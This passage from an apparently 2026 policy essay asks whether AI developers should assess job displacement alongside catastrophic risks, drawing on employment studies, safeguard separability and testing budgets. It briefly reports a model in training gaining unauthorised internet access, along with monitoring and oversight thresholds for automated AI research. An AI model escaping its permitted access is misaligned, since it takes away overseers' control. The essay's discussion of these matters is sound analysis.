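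Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment relative to either older graduates or young people without degrees. They used the American government's monthly household survey to compare June, July and August 2026 with earlier summers. The result held when they also counted people who wanted a job but were not classed as unemployed, which raised the rate by nearly two percentage points. Unemployment among graduates aged 22 to 25 was 7.3%, according to Reporter.gr's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη «σκοτώνει» θέσεις εργασίας για τους αποφοίτους πανεπιστημίων;*. Summer averages since 2022 have ranged from 6.3% to 7.8%, according to TechRadar's *New data suggests recent grads aren't being hit by AI effect*.

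The two studies can both be right. Fairlie and Wu count a graduate who wanted to write software but works in a café as employed, while the payroll records contain one fewer young programmer. A household survey also reaches relatively few recent graduates, so it could miss a modest effect. Fairlie and Wu's result is good evidence against a sudden surge in graduate unemployment, but it cannot show that AI has had no influence on which jobs graduates get.

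Remote work is the main rival explanation, since managers may be reluctant to hire beginners whom they cannot train in person. Researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York think it accounts for 64% of the rise in young graduates' unemployment since the pandemic, according to The Daily Upside's *Don’t Blame AI for College-Grad Unemployment*. Fairlie and Wu also find some link between remote work and unemployment in 2026. In the Stanford data, however, adjusting for remote work alone reduces the 17.9-point difference only to 15.2. These findings are only partly comparable, because the New York researchers study unemployment up to 2025 and the Stanford group studies employment within exposed occupations up to mid-2026. Youth unemployment has also risen in Europe, where the European Central Bank thinks the evidence is not yet enough to blame either generative AI or remote work in particular,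 according to *The Capability Transfer* (2026).

In September 2023, only 3.7% of American firms told the Census Bureau that they used AI, according to Employ America's *Don't Blame AI for the Rise in Recent Graduate Unemployment*. By then, recent graduates had been losing ground to other workers for years, and AI is unlikely to have caused much of that when so few firms used it.

The Census figure, however, counts firms rather than workers, so it would hardly change if a few very large employers adopted AI. Some employers may also have cut hiring because they expected to automate later, which the figure would not capture. It is also three years old, and firms have increased their use of AI since then. The figure makes AI an unlikely cause of the early weakness in graduate hiring, but it can't show whether AI has weakened hiring further in 2026.

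Some evidence even links AI adoption to growth in entry-level jobs. NPR's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) describes a study of more than 21,000 American firms by Ramp, a financial software company, and Revelio Labs, which analyses workforce data. At the firms that invested most in AI, entry-level headcount grew by 12% in the two years after adoption. But firms that are already growing may be more likely to buy AI, and they may be taking business from rivals whose staff are shrinking.

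AI has probably reduced the hiring of young people in some occupations, though nobody can yet say by how much. Even if all of the Stanford gap were due to AI, no one could say how much of it came from OpenAI's models, Anthropic's or Google's. That supports the objection, because a developer deciding whether to release a model would need to know how many jobs that model would eliminate. Economists cannot work this out even after the release, with payroll records for millions of people.

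### Cyberattacks and pathogens also depend on their surroundings

Advocates of assessing effects on jobs can reasonably reply that the risks developers already test for also depend on the world outside the model. A model that can explain how to make a pathogen leads to an outbreak only if someone wants one, can get a laboratory and materials, and is not caught. Narayanan and Kapoor use this fact to argue that tests of models reveal little about bioterrorism, but developers still run them.

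Shah and colleagues take these surroundings into account when they plan for misuse. They consider who might attack and why, and they set capability thresholds according to how much a model adds to existing tools. They expect to revise those thresholds as society adapts. They also concede that one developer's restraint may achieve little, because an attacker can switch to a less secure model. The copywriting agency likewise switches models when its supplier withdraws. If the ease of switching were enough to exclude effects on jobs from safety assessment, it would also exclude cyberattacks.

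It is uncertain whether AI will increase or reduce employment. The same uncertainty applies to cyberattacks, though not to biological weapons. A model that finds software flaws helps the people who repair them as well as the people who exploit them, so whether attacks become more common depends on who uses it first and how quickly. Despite this uncertainty, OpenAI makes a model's release depend on its cybersecurity tests.

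Misuse and economic disruption differ in how much one actor's choice affects the harm. A developer whose model refuses to help an attacker makes the cyberattack harder. Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe misuse in these terms, as harm that would become much less likely if one person behaved differently. An occupation, by contrast, shrinks because thousands of employers make separate decisions, and no single employer could save it by deciding differently.

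Even so, they wanted the structural view to complement the study of misuse and accidents, which often have structural causes themselves, and not to serve as a list of harms to leave out of safety work. One example they give is the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, but investigators found that it had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched that brake off because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad next to its competitors. Although competition helped cause the accident, self-driving cars still need testing.

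Advocates can also point out that a test may be a useful warning even if it is a poor forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend using safety tests this way, to learn what the newest models make possible so that others can prepare defences, mostly outside the model. They consider it less useful to test whether people can misuse a model, because the answer will always be yes.

For jobs, such a warning would allow a sensible division of work between developers and governments. Suppose a developer's tests show that a new model lets one customer-support agent do the work of three. The developer does not know how demand for customer support responds to price, but a labour ministry could estimate it. The ministry could then use the earlier formula, with 3 in place of 2, which gives a 20% fall in employment if the elasticity is 0.8 and a 58% fall if it is 0.2. It could not calculate either figure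 without the developer's result. The range is wide and depends on the same assumptions as before, but either figure would be a reason to start planning.

The Stanford study gives a rough idea of how reliable this kind of warning might be, because its exposure ratings estimate which tasks language models could automate. Employment of young workers rose in only about 30% of the most exposed occupations, compared with about 60% of the least exposed. A prediction that it would not rise in any of the most exposed occupations would therefore have been right for about 70% of them. That is accurate enough to help a government decide where to look first, but too often wrong to justify withholding a model from everyone, including people who would have benefited from it.

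Shah and colleagues recommend a similar approach to risks that fall short of severe harm. They would have developers release technology in stages, track problems through monitoring and incident reports, and add stricter measures once they know what goes wrong. For jobs, this would mean publishing usage data, as Anthropic does. The Stanford group's most direct evidence on how AI affects employment came from that data, which outsiders could not have collected.

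The objection therefore defeats the case for making a model's release depend on the job losses it might cause. It does not count against listing economic disruption as an assessment domain, and it counts against reporting test scores only if developers present them as forecasts.

### Regulating the economy instead of the model

Someone can accept nearly all of this objection and still want more regulation. In *The Human Utility Factor*, the independent researcher Kandasamy (2026) agrees that rules about individual models cannot detect displacement, but concludes that governments need rules for the whole economy. Kandasamy compares 32 laws, standards and company policies on AI and finds that none sets a numerical limit on damage to the wider economy. A firm could obey every provision of the European Union's AI Act and still eliminate thousands of jobs.

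Kandasamy blames the design of these rules, all of which test whether a particular system behaves safely in its intended use. They miss displacement because it results from many uses of AI that each comply with them. Kandasamy also argues that an economy may absorb automation for a long time and then change abruptly, and that the damage is hard to undo because displaced workers lose their skills.

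The proposed solution is a score for a whole economy, the Human Utility Factor, which multiplies measures of people's agency, their wellbeing and economic stability. Because the measures are multiplied, one bad result lowers the score sharply even when the other two are good. Results of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, for example, average 0.63, but their product is only 0.08. The score depends on how far firms automate, how much the government redistributes and how many people have work. From these, Kandasamy derives a best level of automation and a minimum level of redistribution, below which no amount of automation would improve welfare. Governments could write such limits into an annex to the AI Act.

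A developer directly controls none of these three things, and none is a property of a model. The proposal is therefore an argument for economic policy with numerical targets, and it does not support a test that a model must pass before release.

Kandasamy's diagnosis is more convincing than the score. In a computer simulation, agents that followed rules derived from the formula came within 0.2 hours a week of the best level of automation. This result confirms the algebra but doesn't show that real economies work this way. Agents that learned by trial and error instead achieved a good score with a great deal of automation and little redistribution. Kandasamy responds that governments would have to enforce a minimum level of redistribution separately, which amounts to admitting that the score alone would not protect workers.

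Some of the paper's economic evidence is also doubtful. Kandasamy uses an index that adjusts GDP per person for inequality and then divides it by consumer prices, even though the GDP figures are already adjusted for inflation. If prices rose by 20% while real incomes and inequality stayed the same, the index would fall by 17%. Kandasamy compares the index's decline after 2022 with the growth of AI investment, but part of that decline must reflect the high inflation of those years. Kandasamy defends using both measures of inflation because they cover different goods, but that difference only justifies choosing one over the other.

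American employers attributed 54,836 job cuts to AI in 2025, about 13 times as many as in 2023. These figures are hard to interpret because they rely on employers' own explanations, and a company may prefer to cite automation rather than poor sales. Kandasamy accepts that such cuts are still a small part of all job losses and does not claim that AI will necessarily destabilise economies.

The possibility of abrupt change deserves more attention than the score, because it would make early warning from developers more valuable. If employment held steady until automation reached some critical level and then fell sharply, the fall would be hard to predict from past employment statistics. Even a rule for the whole economy might therefore depend on developers publishing their test results, although the government would decide whether to slow automation.

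## Whether a developer can reduce displacement without removing the product's value

The next objection is that a developer has no useful way to change a new model after publishing test results that show it can do nearly all of an accounts clerk's work. When tests show that a model could help someone make a pathogen, the developer can train it to refuse that help and still sell it to everyone else. But a model that displaces clerks does so by processing invoices, which is what its customers pay for.

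The objection's two premises are that safeguards work by separating harmful uses from wanted ones, and that in labour automation the harmful use and the wanted use are the same act. If both are true, no safeguard can reduce displacement while keeping the benefit, and a rule requiring such a safeguard before release would amount to a ban.

Separability is the degree to which a developer can tell harmful uses of a capability from wanted ones and block only the harmful ones. OpenAI relies on separability when it says in its Preparedness Framework that reducing risk "generally does not require reducing capability". The objection treats displacement as an exception to this claim.

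### An ability that counts as progress and as risk

OpenAI's goal supports the second premise. Its charter centers on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the company defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson quote this definition in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (2026) to explain why so many workers are pessimistic about AI. A system that met the definition could do most of the work people are now paid for, so a developer could not remove the threat to jobs without giving up AGI.

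OpenAI also measures its progress towards this kind of ability with *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that covers 44 mostly digital occupations whose members together earn about $3 trillion a year in the United States. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned their own work into 1,320 tasks, which take an expert about seven hours each. Another expert in the same occupation then compares unlabelled work from a model and a person. The score is the share of comparisons in which the model's work is judged at least as good. The best model in the 2025 tests, Claude Opus 4.1, scored 47.6% on a subset of 220 tasks.

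A displacement test would look much like GDPval, except that a high score would be a bad result. Patwardhan and colleagues present GDPval partly as an early indicator of AI's economic effects, because statistics on adoption and growth arrive late. OpenAI therefore already has most of what it would need to report on jobs. If it also had to withhold models that scored too high, it would be withholding them because they had improved in the way it intended.

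Still, a model could score well and leave a professional with plenty to do. Patwardhan and colleagues also estimate the savings when an expert asks a model first, reviews the result and does the task herself if it isn't good enough. For example, if a task takes her seven hours, a review takes one and she accepts half the results, she needs 4.5 hours on average. GDPval's instructions also contain all the context a task requires, whereas professionals often have to find out what a client wants. The models did worse when the instructions left context out.

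### The same 400 invoices from three customers

Imagine that three customers each send a model 400 supplier invoices with the same instruction to match every invoice to an order, enter the amounts and list anything that looks wrong. A clerk needs a 40-hour week to do this by hand. With the model, someone needs about four hours to check the results.

Of three customers, only the first is directly displacing anyone. It is a firm that plans to dismiss its clerk once the model proves reliable. The second is a small firm that never had a clerk, whose owner has been doing the invoices at night. The third is a clerk at another company who wants to spend the time she saves on chasing late payments and settling disputes with suppliers.

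OpenAI describes three safeguards against malicious users. The model can refuse harmful requests, the company can monitor use and intervene, or the company can give access only to people it trusts. Each safeguard requires information that distinguishes harmful users from the rest.

A model decides whether to refuse a request mainly from what the request contains. A request for help making a pathogen more contagious contains enough information for the model to decline it without disappointing many people. The three invoice requests are identical, and none of them mentions staff. The model could ask what the customer intends, but the first firm could lie or might not have decided yet. OpenAI also considers erasing dangerous knowledge from a model, which might work for a few crucial steps in making a weapon. But processing invoices takes reading, arithmetic and some bookkeeping, and a model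 without these skills would be of little use to anyone.

Refusing such requests would also conflict with how OpenAI wants its models to behave. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that the company reorganised its Model Spec in October 2026 around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. Another of the five is minimising harm, so an advocate of assessing job displacement could argue that the model should take the clerk's loss into account, but the model still couldn't tell which customer to refuse.

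Monitoring lets the developer look at patterns over time. OpenAI uses other models to flag suspicious requests, passes difficult cases to human reviewers and bans users who break its rules. Someone who probes one company's network after another leaves a suspicious pattern, but the invoice customers all send an ordinary batch every week. The first firm differs from the others only in its payroll, which the developer can't see and which changes only after the model has done the work. Banning the firm then might force it to hire a clerk again, but the harm would already have happened.

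Monitoring is more useful for producing statistics. Anthropic automatically classifies the tasks people give its Claude models. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share in which Claude supports a person's work has risen from 47% in 2025 to 52%. A labour ministry could learn something from such figures, but they describe how people work with the model, not what happens to their colleagues. For example, a clerk who checks every entry with Claude may be doing the work of two people her employer has dismissed.

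Access restrictions work by distinguishing between customers. OpenAI's options include verifying identities, relying on established customers and widening access in stages. These measures help against terrorists, because a reputable laboratory is unlikely to be planning an attack. But a verified firm with an excellent record may lawfully plan to shrink its accounts department, and screening would not prevent those dismissals.

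A developer could try to get the missing information by contract. It could require customers to promise not to dismiss anyone whose work the model takes over, and to provide payroll records as proof. But people also retire or are laid off when business is slow, so the developer would have to investigate why each worker left. A legislature could impose the same rule directly on employers, and it would apply whichever model they used.

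Even if the developer knew all its customers' plans, it might not be able to prevent displacement. If it refused to serve the first firm, the small firm's owner would still have lower costs and her evenings free. She might take on more business, some of it from the first firm, which could then dismiss its clerk because it had fewer invoices to process. Her seemingly harmless use of the product would then have displaced the clerk through competition.

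The number of customers also matters. If a model has a million customers who spend equal amounts, and ten of them want to build weapons, a filter that wrongly blocks 1,000 honest customers costs the developer 0.1% of its revenue. But if 300,000 of them use the model to manage with fewer staff, even a filter that blocks only those customers costs the developer 30% of its revenue.

OpenAI's two other kinds of protection don't apply to the first firm. Safeguards against a misaligned model stop it from doing things its users and developer don't want, but here the model does what the firm asked. Security controls keep people from stealing the model, but the firm has paid to use it.

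### Existing domains where harm and benefit overlap

Safeguards should not be required to separate a product's harms from its value completely. OpenAI acknowledges in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that the same cybersecurity skills help defenders and attackers, but it still tracks the risk. It concluded that Astra could, with the right tools and access, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released the model with stronger safeguards, even though its harmful and beneficial uses could not be fully separated.

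Harmful uses are easier to filter in cybersecurity than in automation because some of the necessary information exists when the request arrives. A hospital's security team can prove that it runs the hospital's network, which an outsider can't do, so a developer can give verified defenders more help than it gives strangers. Some honest researchers will lose access and some attackers will get through, but the filter still does some good. In the invoice example, the first firm could prove that the invoices were its own, but the developer would learn nothing from this about the firm's plans for the clerk.

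AI self-improvement is a harder case for the objection. OpenAI wants its models to speed up AI research, and it tracks their ability to do so as a risk. A model reaches the High threshold if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with what they had in 2024. At this threshold, OpenAI's guidelines call only for security controls, not for making the model refuse research tasks. OpenAI also treats the threshold as a milestone by which it should have made significant progress on safety research, operations and security.

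OpenAI's Critical threshold is fully automated AI research. A model would meet it if it were a superhuman research scientist, or if it had, for several months, cut the time needed for a new generation of models to a fifth of what it was in 2024. OpenAI's guidelines then call for halting further development until the company has specified adequate safeguards.

This is strong evidence against the first premise. A threshold can be useful without a filter, because it can mark when people need to have prepared. An advocate of assessing job displacement could propose a similar threshold for work. A developer whose model reached it would have to warn labour ministries and share its test results with them, but the model could still process invoices as before.

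The parallel has limits, because OpenAI is the main user of its own automated research and can slow it down or add supervision without asking anyone. The danger is that research will outrun human oversight, and closer oversight can reduce that danger while perhaps preserving much of the gain in speed. For displaced clerks, the equivalent would be income support and help finding new work, which a developer is poorly placed to provide.

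The objection therefore applies to making a model's release depend on safeguards that would block displacement, but not to listing economic disruption as an assessment domain or reporting on it, even if the reporting includes a threshold at which others begin to prepare.

### Releasing models more slowly

A developer that can't separate harmful uses from wanted ones could still delay them all. Delay would give workers and governments time to adjust, and customers would get the product's value later instead of losing it. Until then, though, the small firm's owner would have to keep working at night, and the clerk who wanted to chase late payments would have to wait too.

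Events in 2026 suggest that developers will sometimes accept such delays. In August, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its stricter security requirements. It also expanded its monitoring, which adds about 20% in computing overhead, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). On 20 September, a model in training gained limited internet access through a flaw in the network's configuration. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, reports that OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. The company also held back GPT-6.1 Astra and acknowledged in November that its new requirements "slow the pace of model releases".

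*We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry and seeking global cooperation. Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would examine the alignment of the company's models, its safeguards and its monitoring, a list that does not include employment.

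The pauses show that a leading developer can withstand a delay, but they are weaker evidence that a delay would help protect jobs. OpenAI stopped while it dealt with problems in its own systems, such as the hole in its network. A developer that paused to protect clerks' jobs would be waiting for retraining places, wage insurance or new jobs, which it couldn't supply itself, and it would have no obvious way to decide when there were enough.

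The delays were also short by the standards of labour markets. OpenAI's halt in September lasted 11 days, while the best policy in Beraja and Zorzi's economic model adds six years to the half-life of automation.

Competition limits how long any delay could last. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that open models, which anyone can download and run, are about four months behind the best closed ones. So if every closed developer held back a new model, firms might have an open substitute in about four months, unless work on open models also slowed. If only one developer held back, its customers might be able to switch to a competitor's model immediately.

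A four-month delay would still have some value. A clerk on $48,000 a year would earn another $16,000, and a government with advance warning could expand its unemployment services. But most people would need much longer to train for a new profession.

OpenAI may adjust its requirements for the risks it tracks if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards. The adjustment must not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and OpenAI must announce it publicly and remain more protective than the other developer. A similar clause for jobs would apply almost immediately, because it is normal for rivals to sell products such as invoice processing.

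### Designing AI that makes workers more valuable

Acemoglu and colleagues challenge the second premise more directly. They argue that AI has as much potential to extend people's skills as to replace them, and that companies are neglecting this potential. They define pro-worker technologies as those that "make human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding worker capabilities".

They illustrate the choice with three imaginary tools for aircraft mechanics. The first guides an untrained person through each repair, so airlines no longer have to pay for a mechanic's expertise. The second helps trained mechanics diagnose difficult faults, recommends tests and completes the paperwork. The third teaches mechanics to maintain spacecraft, a growing field with few experts. All three help keep aircraft or spacecraft running, but they affect mechanics' wages very differently. If developers could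 build the second and third tools instead of the first, they could reduce displacement and still sell something valuable.

According to Acemoglu and colleagues, only technologies that create new tasks are unambiguously good for workers. Fibre optic cables, for example, gave electricians work that required new expertise, whereas a robot that installs cables would make some of their existing expertise worthless. An electric cable stripper lets electricians work faster, but its effect on their pay is uncertain because prices for their services may fall. Tools that let less expert people do expert work, such as one that assists mechanics, can help newcomers but hurt experienced workers.

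One reason for their optimism is that an imperfect tool can still help a skilled person. A doctor can use an imperfect second opinion, but a firm that hands a task over entirely needs the machine to be right almost every time. This is a good reason to expect collaboration while models make frequent mistakes, but it becomes weaker as models improve, because a firm has less need for someone to catch rare errors.

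A delivery platform in China designed a tool that helped workers by removing an obstacle to a job they were already good at. Couriers there often have to phone customers to get into buildings, so those with hearing impairments completed fewer orders and received worse reviews. In 2024 the platform's developers added a chatbot that converted between text and speech during calls. The difference in reviews disappeared, and the couriers with hearing impairments went on to outperform the others.

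However, the platform chose to build that tool for those couriers. The developer of a general model usually sells to thousands of companies, and they make such choices themselves. Acemoglu and colleagues compare Empowerment Companion, an AI assistant that guides cleaners through their work and checks the results, with Amazon Flex, the app through which Amazon hires, monitors and dismisses delivery drivers. They guess that the two use similar technology and conclude that the difference is one of "intention rather than technology". They say employers might eventually use Empowerment Companion to monitor and control people too.

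The same general model could therefore be behind all three tools for mechanics. Harm can be partly separated from benefit when someone designs a product or reorganises a workplace, but much less so when a developer decides whether to release a model. Acemoglu and colleagues say that pro-worker AI is "not a fundamentally distinct technology" but a different vision of how to use technology. Most of their nine policy proposals are for governments, and none is a test that a model must pass before release. The proposals for governments include supporting suitable AI in health care and education, reforming taxes and giving workers more say.

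They also explain why developers might not choose worker-friendly designs on their own. Some employers will automate well-paid jobs even if this somewhat lowers productivity, and developers build what those employers will buy. Developers may also see little point in building tools for workers if they expect AGI to replace those workers soon.

The economist Joshua Gans doubts that anyone can say which technologies are pro-worker. Expertise is valuable partly because it is scarce, so a tool that gives more people an ability tends to lower that ability's value. He points out that education has the same effect. Literate people lost an advantage when everyone learned to read, but no one concludes that schools are bad for workers.

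Gans also examines an AI assistant for teachers that Acemoglu and colleagues recommend. The assistant might make teachers' skills more valuable, or it might let more people teach well and so increase competition for teaching jobs. He thinks it is hard to know in advance which will happen, and that economists should instead identify what the market fails to price. This is an objection to requiring models to be pro-worker, since developers couldn't apply that standard reliably, but not to building tools like the couriers' chatbot, whose benefits to its users were easy to check.

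### Testing people and models together

If benchmarks influence what developers build, changing them might lead to more worker-friendly AI. *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game* (Haupt and Brynjolfsson, 2025) argues that tests of AI working alone steer research towards replacing people, and that researchers should make more use of "centaur evaluations", in which a person and an AI system solve a task together. Kulveit and colleagues similarly want developers to publish results for human-AI teams alongside the usual scores.

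Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI should not be an imitation game* sets out how to compare models this way. It expresses a team's performance as Y = f(K, L), where K is the computing budget and L is human time. Researchers measure the person alone, f(0, L), the model alone, f(K, 0), and the two together, f(K, L). They can then calculate how much each adds to the other, and how much an extra minute of human time improves the result.

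For example, researchers might give a clerk four hours to process the 400 invoices. Working alone, she finishes 40. With two different models, the number of correct invoices might be as follows.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 390 | 340 |
| Clerk and model together | 396 | 399 |
| Added by the clerk | 6 | 59 |

Model A would rank first on an ordinary benchmark, but model B would do better in a centaur evaluation, perhaps because it marks the entries it is unsure of so that the clerk knows where to look. Kulveit and colleagues cite supporting research by Bansal and co-workers, who found that the most accurate AI isn't always the best teammate, since people may struggle to predict when it will be wrong.

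A better team score doesn't guarantee that the firm will keep its clerk. Suppose her four hours cost $100, the two models cost the same, and each mistake costs $50 to correct. Using model A alone costs the firm $500 in mistakes, while using model B with the clerk costs $150 including her wages, so the firm keeps her. If a mistake costs only $5, model A alone costs $50 and model B with the clerk costs $105, so the firm doesn't keep her. Even if she stays, these invoices take four hours of her week instead of 40, so she needs other work to fill the rest.

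Like GDPval, centaur evaluations therefore do not forecast employment. They do measure whether a person still improves the result, and by how much. If that contribution fell towards zero in one occupation after another, it would be a clearer warning to governments than a rising score for models working alone.

The main practical difficulties are that recruiting people costs more and takes longer than running a model on a fixed set of questions, and that results vary with participants' skill, including their skill at using AI. Kulveit and colleagues propose reserving tests with real people for systems close to deployment and using cheaper tests before that, including some that replace the person with an AI simulation. They warn that such simulations probably underrepresent fatigue, emotion and bias.

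A proposed first study would use real software problems to compare four conditions: people alone, AI alone, people working with AI in real time, and people working with AI at intervals. Researchers would also test participants without AI before and after, to see whether they had learned anything. This would help distinguish a tool that builds expertise from one that only supplies answers.

Few such tests exist, and the Stanford Digital Economy Lab describes its own as still in preparation. *CentaurEval* (2025), a coding benchmark, compares people, AI and the two together. Twelve of its 15 best performers reported using AI for high-level reasoning about a problem as well as for writing code. *UpBench* (2025) includes people in its evaluation of AI on tasks from the labour market.

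Developers could adapt tests they already run. Kulveit and colleagues observe that tests for dangerous capabilities are essentially tests of a human-AI team, since they measure what a malicious person could achieve with a model's help. Anthropic ran trials of this kind with novices for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It could run similar trials with clerks and publish the results without withholding any model.

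## Whether a wider scope weakens testing for catastrophes

Another objection is that assessing effects on jobs would make developers and governments worse at finding dangers that could kill thousands of people at once. Trials with clerks, for example, would use money and staff time that Anthropic could otherwise spend on testing for biological weapons risks.

The objection combines three claims, any of which could be true without the others. The first is that testing resources are fixed, so adding a domain takes time from the existing ones. The second is that a verdict of "safe" becomes less informative as it covers more domains. The third is that decision-makers pay less attention to rare disasters when the same report also covers common harms.

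### What a fourth domain would cost

Suppose an institute has 12 tester-weeks for each new model and splits them evenly between biological weapons, cyberattack and loss of control. If the model is dangerous in one of these domains, the chance that testers detect the danger is 1 − exp(−0.3w), where w is the number of weeks they spend on that domain. The first week gives them a 26% chance, and each further week adds less than the one before.

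With four weeks per domain, testers have a 70% chance of finding a given danger. If the institute adds jobs as an equal fourth domain, each domain gets three weeks, and the chance of finding a danger in the original three falls to 59%.

| Arrangement | Weeks for each original domain | Chance of finding a danger there |
|---|---|---|
| Three domains, 12 weeks | 4 | 70% |
| Jobs as an equal fourth domain, 12 weeks | 3 | 59% |
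| Jobs get one week, 12 weeks | 3.7 | 67% |
| Jobs as an equal fourth domain, 16 weeks | 4 | 70% |

These numbers are illustrative, since the 0.3 does not come from data. The loss also depends on the total amount of testing. With 24 tester-weeks, adding jobs as an equal domain would lower the chance from 91% to 83%.

Even if the 12 weeks are fixed, adding jobs could be worth the weaker testing in the original domains. Spending one week on jobs lowers the chance of finding a danger in each original domain by about 3 percentage points, or 9.5 points in total. It raises the chance of finding a danger to jobs from zero to 26%. If a danger is equally likely in every domain, this is worthwhile if finding a danger to jobs is at least 37% as valuable as finding one in an original domain.

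Many people would doubt that a week spent testing for job displacement is worth the time it takes from testing for catastrophes. A developer has no useful safeguard against displacement, so the benefit of that week would have to come from warning governments.

### Whether economists compete with virologists

Tester-weeks are mostly not interchangeable between domains, although the calculation treats them as if they were. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes how developers ask specialists which missing skills stop novices from making a weapon. A labour economist can't answer that question, and a virologist can't estimate how many more product descriptions customers will order if the price halves.

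The two kinds of assessment also need different resources. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls on Congress to fund controlled biological facilities and secure networks for practising cyberattacks. Neither would help anyone study employment, which takes payroll records, surveys and data on how customers use a model.

Money can move between domains, though, and some government testers have little of it. The American centre that tests AI models, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), receives $10 million a year. That is about an eighth of what its British counterpart, UK AISI, gets, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*. UK AISI reports annual funding of £66 million and more than 100 technical staff.

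IFP, an American think tank, estimates that the full cost of a technical employee at the US centre is about $350,000 a year. Four economists would therefore cost $1.4 million, or 14% of the centre's $10 million budget. If the centre cut its tests for catastrophes by the same proportion, the chance of finding a danger in the earlier example would fall from 70% to 64%. In Britain, four economists would take less than 2% of the budget, and a matching cut in tests would lower the chance to 69%.

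The dilution objection is therefore much stronger against having the American centre assess effects on jobs with its present budget than against having the British institute do so. It is weaker still against a large developer, which has billions of dollars in revenue and could hire four economists without dismissing anyone.

The American centre would be short of money even if it did no work on economics. IFP estimates that it needs $84 million a year to carry out all its tasks under the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. According to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*, Representative Jay Obernolte thinks it needs nearly $100 million. His bill to give the centre a basis in law provides $20 million.

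The centre also has duties that have little to do with catastrophes. Its parent agency, NIST, lists the centre's focus areas as including AI adoption across the American economy and tracking competition with China (NIST, 2026). Anyone who opposes a jobs domain because it would spread the centre too thinly should have doubts about these duties too.

Recruitment is a separate constraint. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress that people able to test AI models can easily earn more in the private sector, according to FedScoop. An institute that can't find enough virologists at the salaries it is allowed to pay won't find more by turning economists away.

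### How long testers have before a release

Domains might also compete for the time between the end of a model's training and its release, which evaluators have often complained is too short. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that testers had six months for GPT-4 but sometimes less than a week for newer models, which one tester called reckless.

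METR said it had "relatively little time" to test OpenAI's o3 model that spring, according to TechTwisted's *AI Safety Concerns Rise as OpenAI's Testing Partner Reveals Limited Evaluation Time*. OpenAI denied that it was compromising on safety.

Some later testing windows were longer. METR had access to GPT-5 for four weeks before its release. This is apparently the longest documented period for a recent model, according to *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, miclchen's compilation of disclosures by developers and evaluators. The European Union's Code of Practice describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most systemic risks and testing methods.

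The time needed for testing depends on the test. Automated comparisons with earlier models take days, according to Frontier Model Forum, and tests of the particular skills an attacker lacks take from a few days to a couple of weeks. Trials that measure how much a model helps real novices are "extremely resource intensive", and developers may not be able to run them on every model. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, released in 2026, because it expected the necessary experiments to take too long to develop.

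Assessing economic disruption doesn't necessarily leave less time for catastrophe testing, even though time before release is scarce, because two teams can work at once. If a developer allows 20 days, the virologists and the economists each have 20 days. They compete for resources only if both need the same engineers to set up the model, the same computing power or the same executives to read the results.

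The most serious of these conflicts may be over computing power. The British institute warned in July 2026 that low-budget tests can understate what a model can do in cybersecurity and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). If testers used computing power to test accounting work instead of giving a model longer to attempt a cyberattack, the developer might underestimate the danger.

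A jobs assessment can mostly avoid competing with catastrophe testing for time before a model's release. Data on how customers use a model exist only after release, so collecting them doesn't take time from earlier testing. Trials with clerks need not happen before every release either. The Frontier Model Forum suggests running trials with novices periodically, to judge the risk from current models as a whole, and a developer could study clerks on a similar schedule.

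In the complaints of 2025 and 2026, critics also did not blame the number of domains. They usually explained OpenAI's short deadlines by its race with competitors. If a company sets its release date first and then fits in the testing, dropping a domain may only let it release the model sooner.

Two organisations have narrowed what they cover, but neither seems to have published figures that would show whether its tests for the remaining risks improved as a result. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that OpenAI stopped treating mass manipulation as a critical risk in April 2025. The British institute gave up research on bias and free speech when it was renamed, according to the technology news site DIGIT.

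Access to models can matter more than scope, because an institute can't test a model it doesn't have, however few risks it covers. Britain's institute depends on voluntary agreements with developers. According to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, the institute said in September 2026 that nobody outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1.

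### What a verdict of "safe" would mean

A wider scope could make test results less informative even if it took no extra time. Suppose that 5% of new models fail a test for catastrophic abilities, that 60% fail a test for effects on jobs, and that the two results are independent. If an assessor gives a single verdict and fails any model that fails either test, 62% of models will fail. Only about one in 12 of those failures will involve a catastrophic ability, whereas every failure did before the assessor added the jobs test.

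If a model could fail a safety assessment because it was good at office work, an official who read that a model had failed would learn very little. After a dozen such failures, people might start to ignore the verdict.

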